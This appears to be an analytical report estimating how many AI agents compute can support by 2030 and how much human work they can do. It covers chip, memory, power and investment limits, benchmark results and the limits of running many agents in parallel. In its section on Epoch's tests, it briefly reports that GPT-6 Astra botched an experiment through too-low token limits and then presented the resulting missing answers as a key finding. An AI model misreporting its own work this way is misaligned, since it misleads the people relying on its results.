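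AI companies can still get more logic wafers by outbidding other buyers. The supply for 2025's chips was 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers, of which AI used roughly 400,000. Buying the whole supply would give AI chip designers about eight times as many wafers without any new fabs, although outbidding phone makers would be expensive. Buying all the remaining packaging and memory would have added about a tenth at most to AI's supply of each, so growth there has to come from new production lines.

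Chip-packaging capacity has grown quickly. TSMC doesn't publish its capacity, but analysts estimate it was 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later, and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025, according to figures Epoch AI collected. Capacity therefore grew to about 2.6 times its previous level in 2024 and about 1.9 times in 2025. Sales of high-bandwidth memory nearly doubled over 2025, from $18 billion to $35 billion.

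The shares are estimates based on company revenues, chip prices and published specifications, but the contrast between them is too large to be explained by errors. Epoch AI calculates about a 5% chance that the memory demand it tracked for 2025 exceeds its estimate of total supply, which would indicate an error in the figures. The chance is close to zero for packaging. Quarterly figures are less reliable. At the end of 2024, about 38% of the memory seems to have gone to buyers outside the four designers, which is consistent with reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling ahead of American export controls.

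The spare capacity in logic chip production won't last long if AI keeps growing. If AI companies doubled their use of wafers every year, it would rise from 12% of the 2025 supply to 96% of that supply by 2028. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips*, a May 2026 study from the Washington think tank CNAS, already described chip production as a binding constraint on the build-out of AI computing, because new manufacturing capacity takes years to add.

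Of the inputs, memory has the strongest evidence of a shortage. SK Hynix has signed long-term agreements covering more than half of its planned production for 2027 and 2028 (Evertiq, *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030*, 2026). According to Nexithon Technologies' *SK hynix sold out its memory through 2029* (2026), customers are asking for more than twice as much high-bandwidth memory as the company can ship, and its operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 was 80% of revenue. Samsung told investors in October that it had sold all of its 2027 high-bandwidth memory and expected ordinary memory to remain in short supply in 2028 (凤凰网, *三星2027年HBM产能全售罄，预计2028年DRAM供应紧张*, 2026).

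These claims call for some caution, since a memory maker gains when its customers believe that supplies are running out. The claim that SK Hynix has sold out through 2029 also includes deals that it is still negotiating, and buyers in a shortage often ask for more than they need. The signed contracts and the 80% margin are stronger evidence of a shortage. Nvidia's decision to lower the memory speed it required for its Vera Rubin racks by 13% also suggests one. Nexithon Technologies interprets that change as a way to let more of the available memory qualify.

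Building more of any of these lines requires machines that are slow to arrive. Most of the equipment for advanced fabs comes from ASML, a Dutch company whose lithography machines print the finest circuit patterns, and Epoch AI gives a delivery time of 12 to 18 months. Including installation and the months a fab needs to reach a good yield, upgrading an existing fab takes about two years, and building a new one takes four to five. Construction of TSMC's fab in Arizona was expected to take about three years, and permits can add more time. If a company decided in December 2026 to build a new fab, it would therefore produce few chips there before 2031.

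### Buildings, electricity and money

A finished chip needs a data centre with enough power and cooling. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre usually takes one to two years to build, and that the very largest, which draw a gigawatt or more, take one to three. Some projects fall outside these ranges. xAI finished its Colossus site in Memphis, with more than 100,000 H100 chips, in 122 days, while Meta's Hyperion, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, will take four or five years. Positron AI, which makes low-power servers, says in *Inference drives two-thirds of AI workloads, changing chip deployment* (Knight, 2026) that modular data centres can be producing tokens in 90 to 120 days. That is a vendor's claim, and it counts only the time after the operator has land and power.

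Power is often the slower part. A site needs either a grid connection, which can take years where many projects are waiting, or its own generators. A few companies make most of the world's large gas turbines. Large American power plants have taken two to six years to build. Epoch AI expects two to three years for AI, because the companies involved can pay to remove some of the usual delays.

According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the AI industry's power capacity in January 2026 was comparable to New York State's peak demand of around 30 gigawatts. The power capacity of OpenAI's data centres grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, roughly tripling each year. Its compute roughly quadrupled each year, so each watt delivered about a third more computing every year.

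If the whole industry's compute kept growing 3.3 times a year and compute per watt kept improving at the same rate, the industry's power use would have to grow about 2.5 times a year. Starting from 30 gigawatts, it would reach nearly 3,000 gigawatts by the end of 2030, more than twice the generating capacity of the United States. If compute doubled every year instead, power use would reach about 230 gigawatts. That would still be a huge amount to build in five years, but power companies could conceivably do it.

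Money sets a similar limit. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. The hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, have been increasing their spending by about 70% a year, and it now takes up most of their operating profits. Chips provide about 30% more computing per dollar each year, so 70% more spending buys 1.7 × 1.3 ≈ 2.2 times as much computing. That is a little below the 2.5-fold growth in chip sales since 2024.

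Even that pace would be hard to keep up. Spending that started at $1 trillion in 2026 and grew 70% a year would reach $8.4 trillion in 2030, around 6 or 7% of world output. Investors might pay this if agents were earning several trillion dollars a year by then, but they will not do so based on a forecast alone. To keep its compute growing fourfold a year, as OpenAI's has, the whole industry would have to more than double its spending every year. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

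The leading developers can grow faster than the industry for a while by taking a larger share of its chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest ran other systems, such as those that choose advertisements and videos on social media. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies that start at 20% and grow a third faster than the industry double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80% within five. The number of agents at work could therefore rise faster than the number of chips, but only until little compute is left to take from other uses.

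### Supply and demand for tokens

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to produce tokens with a fixed model was growing by a factor of about 3.4 a year. Demand seemed to be growing about tenfold a year, judging by the number of tokens Google processed and the research firm Exponential View's estimate that all providers together processed 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter.

Epoch AI also estimated demand from software engineers, who are especially keen users of AI. There are about 30 million of them, and 47% of developers in a 2025 survey used AI daily. Some Apple engineers may reportedly spend up to $300 a day on AI, which would buy 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. If all the daily users matched Meta's average of a million tokens a day, they would need about 200 million tokens a second. At the Apple rate, they would need about 4 billion.

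The Nvidia racks in Epoch AI's calculation could produce 6 billion tokens a second with inputs of 25,000 tokens, a typical length for coding agents. With demand growing about three times as fast as supply, it would exceed the racks' capacity in about five months starting from the upper estimate of demand, or in a little over three years starting from the lower one. With inputs of 128,000 tokens, the upper estimate was already eight times what the racks could serve.

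The tenfold growth in tokens overstates growth in demand for one fixed model at a fixed price, which is what the comparison with supply requires. Google and the other providers served ten times as many tokens with only 3.4 times the capacity, so they must have used chips that had been idle, switched to smaller or more efficient models, or counted more text that agents had read before. Epoch AI acknowledges most of these problems and still thinks that demand is probably growing faster than supply.

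Prices are a more direct test, and for now they support Epoch AI's view. Renting a chip for an hour cost about 30% more in May 2026 than at the start of the year. Anthropic has cut its customers' quotas at peak hours and agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for computing at the data centres of xAI, a competitor. Li and Bye worry about a glut of agents at the end of 2027, when many more chips will be running, which is compatible with a shortage in 2026.

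A shortage has more effect on which agents run than on how many. If demand keeps outrunning supply, Epoch AI expects the price of tokens from the largest models to rise. Firms would save those models for work that justifies the expense, such as programming, and other users would move to smaller models that soon match what the large ones can do now. A hospital could probably still afford an agent to summarise records, but a start-up might not be able to afford ten thousand copies of the best model.

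### Why larger steps take longer

When developers needed only a few hundred chips, they could rent them within days. Each larger step involves something slower to build. In 2025 Epoch AI set out the steps as follows:

| What the developer has to do | Spending on compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
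| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of lead time. The delay matters because investors are unlikely to commit a thousand times as much money at once. They prefer to fund one step, see what the resulting models earn, and then decide on the next, so longer lead times delay each decision.

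Epoch AI estimated how longer lead times would affect OpenAI, which then had about $15 billion worth of compute and was increasing it 2.2 times a year. At that pace, the company would have $1 trillion worth in about 2030. Longer lead times would push the date to about 2035. This delay is longer than one might expect for a less than hundredfold increase because delays accumulate over successive rounds of investment.

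The rule of one year per tenfold increase is only a rough estimate. Another passage in the same analysis gives eight months as the central figure and four as a possibility. Lead times can also shrink. Colossus took 122 days to build, companies can apply for permits before they have the money, and a government that treated AI as a wartime project could pay for several steps at once. Investors might also learn to predict what a model will earn before its data centre exists, so they wouldn't have to wait to find out. Robots that build factories would shorten the steps further if they arrive in time.

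The developers' spending has not yet slowed. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, both faster than the 2.2-fold annual growth in the 2025 analysis. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Production can also jump. Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips, doubled the computing power of its shipments in a single quarter of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. That is a tenth of all the computing power the industry had sold by the end of 2025.

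These figures are stronger evidence against an early slowdown than against a late one. Anthropic and OpenAI can triple or quadruple their spending each year because they are renting chips and buildings that other companies had already ordered. They will need new fabs and power plants, which take the longest to build, only when they have used up that capacity, probably towards the end of the decade.

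### How many agents by 2030

Buyers have already ordered the memory for most of the chips that will be running at the end of 2027, so the two sides disagree mainly about 2028 through 2030. Those who expect fast growth to continue can point out that serving capacity has more than tripled each year for several years, that demand still exceeds supply, and that 80% margins give memory makers a strong incentive to expand. But investment, power and fabs would all have to keep pace for serving capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year through 2030.

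Computing capacity would keep growing in each of three slowdown scenarios. If spending keeps growing 70% a year, capacity grows about 2.2 times a year. If lead times delay OpenAI's trillion dollars of compute from 2030 to 2035, spending on compute grows about 1.5 times a year on average and, because chips get cheaper, capacity grows about 2 times a year. If investors lose patience at the end of 2027 and hold spending flat, capacity would increase about fourfold by the end of 2030, because each year's money buys new chips while the old ones keep running for several years. This last estimate assumes that chips added in 2027 make up 60% of the stock at the end of that year.

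The table applies these rates to Li's estimate of 30 to 170 million frontier agents on the chips shipped through 2027, with the model and session length held fixed.

| After 2027 | Yearly growth in serving capacity | Frontier agents at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| The recent trend continues | 3.4 times | 1.2–6.7 billion |
| Spending grows 70% a year | 2.2 times | 320 million–1.8 billion |
| Longer lead times slow spending | 2 times | 240 million–1.4 billion |
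| Spending stays flat | 1.6 times on average | 120–700 million |

Growth of about 2 times a year seems the most likely of these. Continuing the recent trend would, within four years, require several trillion dollars of annual investment and more electricity than the United States can generate. Neither is plausible unless AI first makes the economy much larger. Flat spending is possible if agents earn less than investors hope, but memory contracts that already run into 2028 make it less likely. Even with flat spending, the number of agents would double about every year and a half.

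Efficiency gains would add to this growth, provided employers keep agents on the same tasks. At the low end of the LessWrong estimate, a threefold gain each year, three years of better models and software would multiply the number of agents by 27. The 240 million agents at the bottom of the lead-time range would become about 6.5 billion, each able to do what the best models of 2026 could do. By comparison, there were 5.3 billion people of working age in 2025.

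## How much of a person's work one AI agent can do

Employers could use those billions of agents only for work the models can do, and nobody has a single figure for how much that is. The published tests cover different kinds of work, and the best models' scores range from under half to more than four fifths.

### Tasks, jobs and occupations

A task is a piece of work with a definite result, such as reconciling a month's invoices. A job is everything an employer pays one person to do, including duties the contract doesn't list. An occupation is a category of similar jobs, such as accountancy. Researchers mostly test AI on tasks, because tasks are far easier to set, time and mark than jobs.

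An accountant might spend half her week on invoices and routine reports, and the other half talking to clients, deciding how to treat unusual transactions and answering the auditor. An agent that takes over the first half frees 20 hours, but the firm still needs her for the rest. If all ten accountants in the firm work this way, agents can do half the work but can't fill any of the jobs. The firm might combine the remaining work into five jobs, if five people can keep track of ten people's clients, or it might keep all ten accountants and take on twice as many clients.

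Either way, there is a ceiling. If agents take over a share s of the working time and people still do the rest, output per person can rise at most by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − s)

If agents automate half the time a job takes, they multiply the effective workforce by 2, whether the firm runs ten agents or ten thousand. At 90% the factor is 10, and at 99% it is 100. The last few percent of a job therefore matter much more to the size of the effective workforce than the first half. The hours people spend briefing agents and checking their work also count as time that isn't automated, which lowers the factor.

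Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarises an August 2026 survey in which one in five of 1,106 employed American adults said AI now does work they once handed to a coworker or contractor. Their answers concern tasks, not whole jobs, so a coworker who no longer gets requests for charts may still have plenty of other work.

### Freelance projects from brief to delivery

The Remote Labor Index comes closer than most tests to measuring whole pieces of paid work. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* reports that the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI collected 240 projects from the freelance market in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. The projects represent over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000, or about 25 hours and $600 per project. An agent must complete each project from start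 to finish. Human evaluators then compare the result with what a paid professional delivered, and the automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good.

When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent matched the professional on 6 of 240 projects, or 2.5%. Rates rose steeply over the next year. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for Fable 5.) In November 2026 Anthropic published rates of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, or about 99 projects, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

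With 240 projects, chance alone could move a score of 41% by about six points either way, far too little to explain the trend. Part of the rise came from better scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its session. The Center for AI Safety used a stronger version for the three newer models, which makes it harder to compare models. This makes little difference to an employer, who pays for the model and scaffolding together.

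The 41.3% is a share of projects, and agents may well succeed more often on the short ones. In that case the 99 successful projects contain less than 41% of the hours. On the other hand, the index counts nearly acceptable work as a failure. An animation that needs twenty minutes of repair scores the same as an unreadable file, though a client would gladly take the animation. In a comment on Hong, Burnham and Bye's *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), a reader recalled that 45.6% of failures in the index's early results involved work below professional standard, and 35.7% involved incomplete or malformed files. Better tools can probably fix many of the malformed files, but poor quality is harder to fix.

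### Work inside research organisations

Freelance projects are unusual because a client has already described each one well enough to give it to a stranger. Epoch AI tested models on work that its own staff do for one another. The effort began with one researcher, Anson Ho, who tried in early 2026 to hand his tasks to the best agents of the day. He described the attempt in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* The agents failed every task. Ho forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

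Hong and colleagues widened the experiment to five categories of work, including graphic design and the planning of research projects. They gave models the context and tools an employee would have and graded the results against a list of requirements that an employee's work must meet. A score of 100% means Epoch would be happy to automate the task. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65%. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65% in November. None of the six models in that round met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models analysed a data centre about as well as a contractor would.

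A score of 65% doesn't mean that an agent saves 65% of the work. Hong and colleagues point out that a manager would have rejected or sent back all of these results, and that models may earn their points on the easier items. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models' abilities. A mistake like that invalidates the conclusion, but the work might still meet most of the rubric.

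The failure on every task is also partly due to how Epoch maintains its list. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks as models master them, the list will always consist of tasks agents can't yet do, and the average score will understate progress.

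OpenAI has much more data, drawn from tasks that its researchers delegate to agents. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts these tasks by how long a person would need. Agents completed an estimated 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. The share rose from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The kind of work made an even larger difference than its length. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs models for users.

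Researchers choose what to delegate, so these percentages don't describe a fixed set of tasks. If researchers stop delegating jobs that agents do badly, the success rate rises without any change in the model. It can also fall when a new model impresses them and they give it harder work. OpenAI acknowledges that the mix of tasks has changed. "Without human help" is also a demanding condition. In OpenAI's earlier *Research acceleration* report, from September 2026, an AI classifier judged the outcomes of researchers' sessions, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

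Two other figures from OpenAI allow a crude estimate of what an agent's time is worth. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that each researcher's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. By that answer, six people with agents are worth about as much as ten without. The six would run about 34 agent-workdays a day in place of four colleagues, so it would take roughly 8.5 agent-workdays to replace one human workday.

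At that rate, an agent running around the clock would do the work of half a researcher, compared with 4.2 full-time workers if we count by hours. Li's frontier agents on the chips shipped through 2027 would do the work of about 16 to 85 million people instead of 140 to 720 million. A hypothetical question put to 101 people at one company is weak evidence, and researchers may leave agents running on tasks of little value because the company pays. Even so, the gap is wide enough that the count by hours looks like an upper limit for this kind of work.

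### Longer tasks and professional documents

METR, the group whose software tasks Denain and colleagues used for their token figures, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR times people with relevant expertise, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures how difficult the work is by how long it takes people, and the agent may finish much sooner.

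METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced the current version, which has 228 tasks, including 31 that take people eight hours or more. Horizons have lengthened quickly. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the measure's creators, cites 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. By February 2026, METR estimated 14 hours and 30 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. At an 80% success rate, however, the horizon for Opus 4.6 was 1 hour and 3 minutes.

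Opus 4.6 is now several generations old. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that capabilities are still rising fast and getting harder to measure. One difficulty is the shortage of long tasks. Once a model passes most of the 31, METR has few failures from which to estimate its limit, and an expert needs at least a day to time each new task of that length.

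The best-known test of AI on professional work outside software is OpenAI's GDPval, in which experienced professionals compare a model's document with one produced for the same request by a person in their occupation. When GDPval launched in September 2025, they judged the best model's work at least as good as the human's in nearly half of cases. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that the fields in such tests are poorly chosen. They say GDPval's fields are selected by their share of the economy, although AI's effects are concentrated in a few areas and many ordinary tasks already don't justify the price of a frontier model. Their alternative, GDPx, has 206 tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, law, biology and quantitative trading. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first overall in November 2026 but did poorly at software engineering.

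### How small errors add up

Long tasks consist of many steps, and a mistake at any of them can spoil the result. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and every one of n steps has to be right, it completes the task with probability

P = pⁿ

Suppose an agent prepares a company's annual accounts in 100 steps and has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step. It would finish without a mistake only 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the time, even though an accountant who checked any single step would think the agent excellent.

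| Errors per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | almost 0 |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The same arithmetic makes progress on long tasks look sudden. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% per step raises success on a ten-step task from 90% to 99%, but on a hundred-step task from 37% to 90%. An agent can get the same gain without making fewer mistakes if it catches and fixes nine out of ten of them before they do any damage. People work this way too. Accountants, for example, go back and correct their mistakes during long tasks.

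METR's figures for Opus 4.6 show that real failures don't follow the formula exactly. If the model had made fatal mistakes at a constant rate, a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours would imply an 80% horizon of about 4.7 hours, but METR's estimate is 1 hour and 3 minutes. So the model must fail more short tasks than a constant error rate would predict. Its errors cluster in certain tasks, presumably ones with a step it nearly always gets wrong.

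Copies share blind spots, so running more of them helps less than it would if their errors were independent. With independent errors, ten agents attempting the accounts would produce at least one set without errors 99% of the time, though someone would still have to identify it.

### Why the scores differ

In the autumn of 2025, the best models matched professionals on nearly half of GDPval's tasks but on only 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Since both results come from the best models of the same period, most of the gap must be due to the kind of work tested. GDPval tasks require a document and come with the material needed to write it. A project in the index may require a playable game or a set of architectural drawings, with many files that have to work together.

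Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed both tests and a third, APEX-Agents. They expect progress on all three to correlate with real usefulness. But the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score wouldn't show that agents can do all the work of a profession. In most offices, somebody first has to work out what the task is. A manager who asks for "something on the Danish figures by Thursday" relies on the employee to know which figures to use, who they are for, and what went wrong last time.

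Companies can supply some of this missing context by letting agents read their files and messages. Developers are also training models to deal with gaps. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model fills in routine details from context and asks a question when the answer could change the result. The lack of learning on the job is harder to fix. An employee in her second year is quicker and safer than in her first week because she has absorbed hundreds of small corrections, whereas an agent starts with only its training and whatever notes it receives. Most tests resemble that first week, and the people METR timed also came to each task as outsiders. The comparison therefore makes agents look better than they would against experienced staff.

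Agents also do better when a computer can check the results. Developers can then train a model on millions of attempts, and the agent can test its own work before handing it in. Software can be checked this way more often than graphic design can. But automatic checking can't fully explain the differences in agents' success rates, because OpenAI's agents had their lowest rate, 25%, on code for serving models. Code that passes its tests may still be too slow, or may fail when millions of people use it.

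Epoch's staff found the models weakest at judgement. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's house style but still drew a cluttered chart with everything in it, while Epoch's designer drew a simple one. Hong found that models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which makes them poor judges of when they have finished, however long they run.

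Even the ranking of the two best models depends on the test. GPT-6.2 Astra leads on GDPx, but Fable 5.2 beats it by 17 points on Epoch's tasks. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds Fable 5.2 hardly better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but worth having for difficult, complex or long tasks. This fits the Remote Labor Index, where Fable 5.2 completed about twice as many projects as Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz also cites the researcher Ethan Mollick, who describes Fable 5.2 as "jagged AGI", meaning a system that can do nearly everything people can, but unevenly.

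### How near substitution is

Those who think agents will soon replace people at most computer work can point to how quickly all these measures have risen. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose sixteenfold in thirteen months, and OpenAI's unaided completion rate for two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, calculates that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. Its author expected a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

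A percentage can't keep rising sixteenfold a year, so it is fairer to extend the trend using the odds, the ratio of successes to failures. On the Remote Labor Index, the odds went from 1 to 39 to about 1 to 1.4. If the odds keep improving at that rate, agents will match professionals on 90% of the projects by about September 2027. The same calculation for OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks gives early 2028. Both projections are lines through two points, and a slightly different curve through the same points would move the date by a year or more.

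The opposing view is that agents have taken over the easier work first. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises treating a chart of software tasks as a forecast for knowledge workers in general. OpenAI's data give this view some support. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote in the first eight months of 2026, and the company expects the least automatable tasks to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck. Its researchers still complain about the agents' judgement and about "AI slop". If choosing the right experiment is worth more than running it, agents could take over tasks that fill most of a researcher's hours but account for a much smaller share of the job's value.

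But the hard part has been shrinking too. OpenAI sampled some of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, and the researchers it interviewed credited those ideas to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas. Epoch's average rose 17 points in three weeks with the release of one new model, on tasks its staff had chosen partly because they require judgement.

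For self-contained digital projects, the first view looks right, and a client who can write a clear brief may well have little reason to hire a person by 2028. The evidence for whole jobs is much thinner, because no test yet covers months of work with the same colleagues. The closest thing to a measurement of s comes from Anthropic, which weights the tasks in its AI research and development by human working time. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under supervision. Claude supplied some of the ratings.

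If people did the other 74% unaided, automating that 26% completely would raise output per person by at most a factor of 1.35. Automating 52% would raise that maximum to about 2.1. A maximum of 10 would require Claude to take over 90% of the work, including most of what its users still prefer to do themselves. But people also use AI for the work they still do, and METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with AI assistance probably explaining most of the acceleration.

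## Putting very large numbers of agents to work

A million copies can do close to a million times the work of one if each serves a different customer. An agent that reconciles one company's invoices doesn't need to coordinate with the other copies, and each finished set of accounts is useful on its own. But when many copies work on a single product, such as a new drug, a large program or a better AI model, the millionth may have nothing useful left to do.

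Phil Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, contrasts the effects of duplicating work in manufacturing and in research. Twice the labour, machines and land can produce at least twice as many chairs, because the second set of inputs can repeat what the first does. But Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that two research teams that repeat each other's work produce the same blueprint twice, and the second blueprint is worth almost nothing. Extra researchers therefore speed up progress only if someone can divide the research into different useful tasks and combine the results.

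### Steps that have to wait for one another

Some parts of a project can't start until others have finished. If a fraction q of the work has to happen in sequence, and N agents share the rest equally, the project goes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ (q + (1 − q)/N)

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that steps that must be done in order limit how much parallel processors can speed up a task. The same limit applies to agents. If a software project would take one agent 100 days, including 10 days of such steps, ten agents would finish it in 19 days and a thousand in just over 10. A million agents would finish only about two hours sooner than a thousand.

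Speeding up one part of a process runs into the same limit. In 2025 Google's coding agent AlphaEvolve made a key part of the software for its Gemini models 23% faster, which cut total training time by about 1%, as Faisal (2026) reports in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*. These figures imply that this part took up only about 5% of training time, so even reducing its running time to zero would have saved only about 5%.

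Research contains long chains of steps that must be done in order. Trammell imagines a robot factory that wants to raise its productivity. Adding any number of today's engineers wouldn't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test each improvement, probably over several rounds. In AI research, some calculations in a training run need the results of earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments at the same time, but each experiment still takes as long as before unless the chips or the methods get faster.

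A company also can't avoid the wait by trying every possible version of a model at once. A model with ten trillion parameters, each a single bit, has 2^(10 trillion) possible versions. Trammell calculates that storing them all with today's technology would take up so much space that light would need vastly longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

### Copies that repeat one another

Agents working in parallel can still waste effort by choosing the same thing. If a company has 1,000 promising research directions and 1,000 agents each pick one at random, they will cover about 632 of them. Ten thousand agents will cover almost all 1,000, so ten times as many agents explore only 1.6 times as much. A coordinator who assigned the directions would get full coverage from the first thousand agents and have nothing for the other nine thousand to do. Copies of one model would probably do worse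 than random, because they tend to make the same choices.

Statisticians have a formula for how much independent evidence a group provides when its members tend to agree. For N agents whose answers have an average correlation of ρ (rho), the effective number of agents is

N_eff = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)·ρ)

If the correlation ρ is zero, every agent counts in full. If ρ is fixed above zero, N_eff cannot exceed 1/ρ, however large the team. When ρ is 0.5, a team of any size is worth at most two independent agents, and when ρ is 0.01, a million agents are worth about 100.

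*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) applied this formula to teams of up to 30 agents, mostly copies of small open models. (Max Ringelmann was a French engineer who found that people pull less hard on a rope as their group grows.) Each agent first answered a question by itself, then saw the others' answers and revised its own over two rounds. As teams grew, the variety of their answers levelled off at the equivalent of about 1.2 independent agents on hard multiple-choice questions and about 1.8 on arithmetic problems with free-form answers. When the agents reconsidered only their own earlier answers to the arithmetic problems, 30 of them were equivalent to about six independent agents.

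Discussion caused some of this agreement, and shared training caused the rest. On the multiple-choice questions, the copies agreed almost completely before seeing one another's answers. On the arithmetic problems, measured agreement rose from 0.51 before the debate to 0.78 after it. Debate added little to the accuracy agents could reach by reviewing their own answers. Self-review raised an agent's accuracy by up to 18 percentage points, and accuracy after debating with others differed from that result by at most three points.

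Low variety does no harm when all the copies are right, but they also tended to be wrong on the same questions, where a majority vote can't correct them. Bertalanič and Fortuna tried several remedies, and only mixing models from different families raised the limit on performance. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) compared teams of 2 to 16 agents with the total number of model calls held fixed, and likewise found that mixed teams consistently beat larger teams of identical agents.

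Mixing models from different developers has a limited benefit, because few companies make frontier models. If three developers' models made completely unrelated errors, and errors among copies of each model had a correlation of 0.5, the team would be worth at most six independent agents. Greater intelligence doesn't remove the problem. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

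### What coordination costs

Ten agents can form 45 pairs, twenty can form 190, and a million can form about 500 billion. A very large team therefore needs a hierarchy, as a large company does. With one manager for every ten agents, a million agents need 111,111 managers in six layers, which adds only 11% to the headcount. The bigger problem is lost information, since managers at every layer have to summarise what they pass on. If each summary kept 95% of what mattered, about 74% would remain after all six layers.

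Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured when a team is worth this loss. They compared single agents with teams in 260 set-ups, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task, and gave every set-up the same tools and total compute. Teams with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent at financial analysis, which splits easily into separate questions. Teams whose agents messaged each other directly did 9.2% better at web browsing. In a planning game, where each move changes which moves are possible next, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

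Teams do worse because their agents use part of a fixed compute budget to inform one another, which leaves less for the task. Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent once that agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks, since there was less left to gain. The best models of December 2026 exceed that level on many tests. On this evidence, teams become less useful for a given amount of compute as models improve.

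Owners of copyable workers face a somewhat different choice, however, because they usually add chips when they add agents. A team of ten agents that does worse than one agent with the same total budget may still do better than one agent with a tenth of that budget. The formula Kim and colleagues fitted to their results explains only 37% of the variation in performance, although it correctly predicts the best arrangement for 87% of set-ups not used to fit it.

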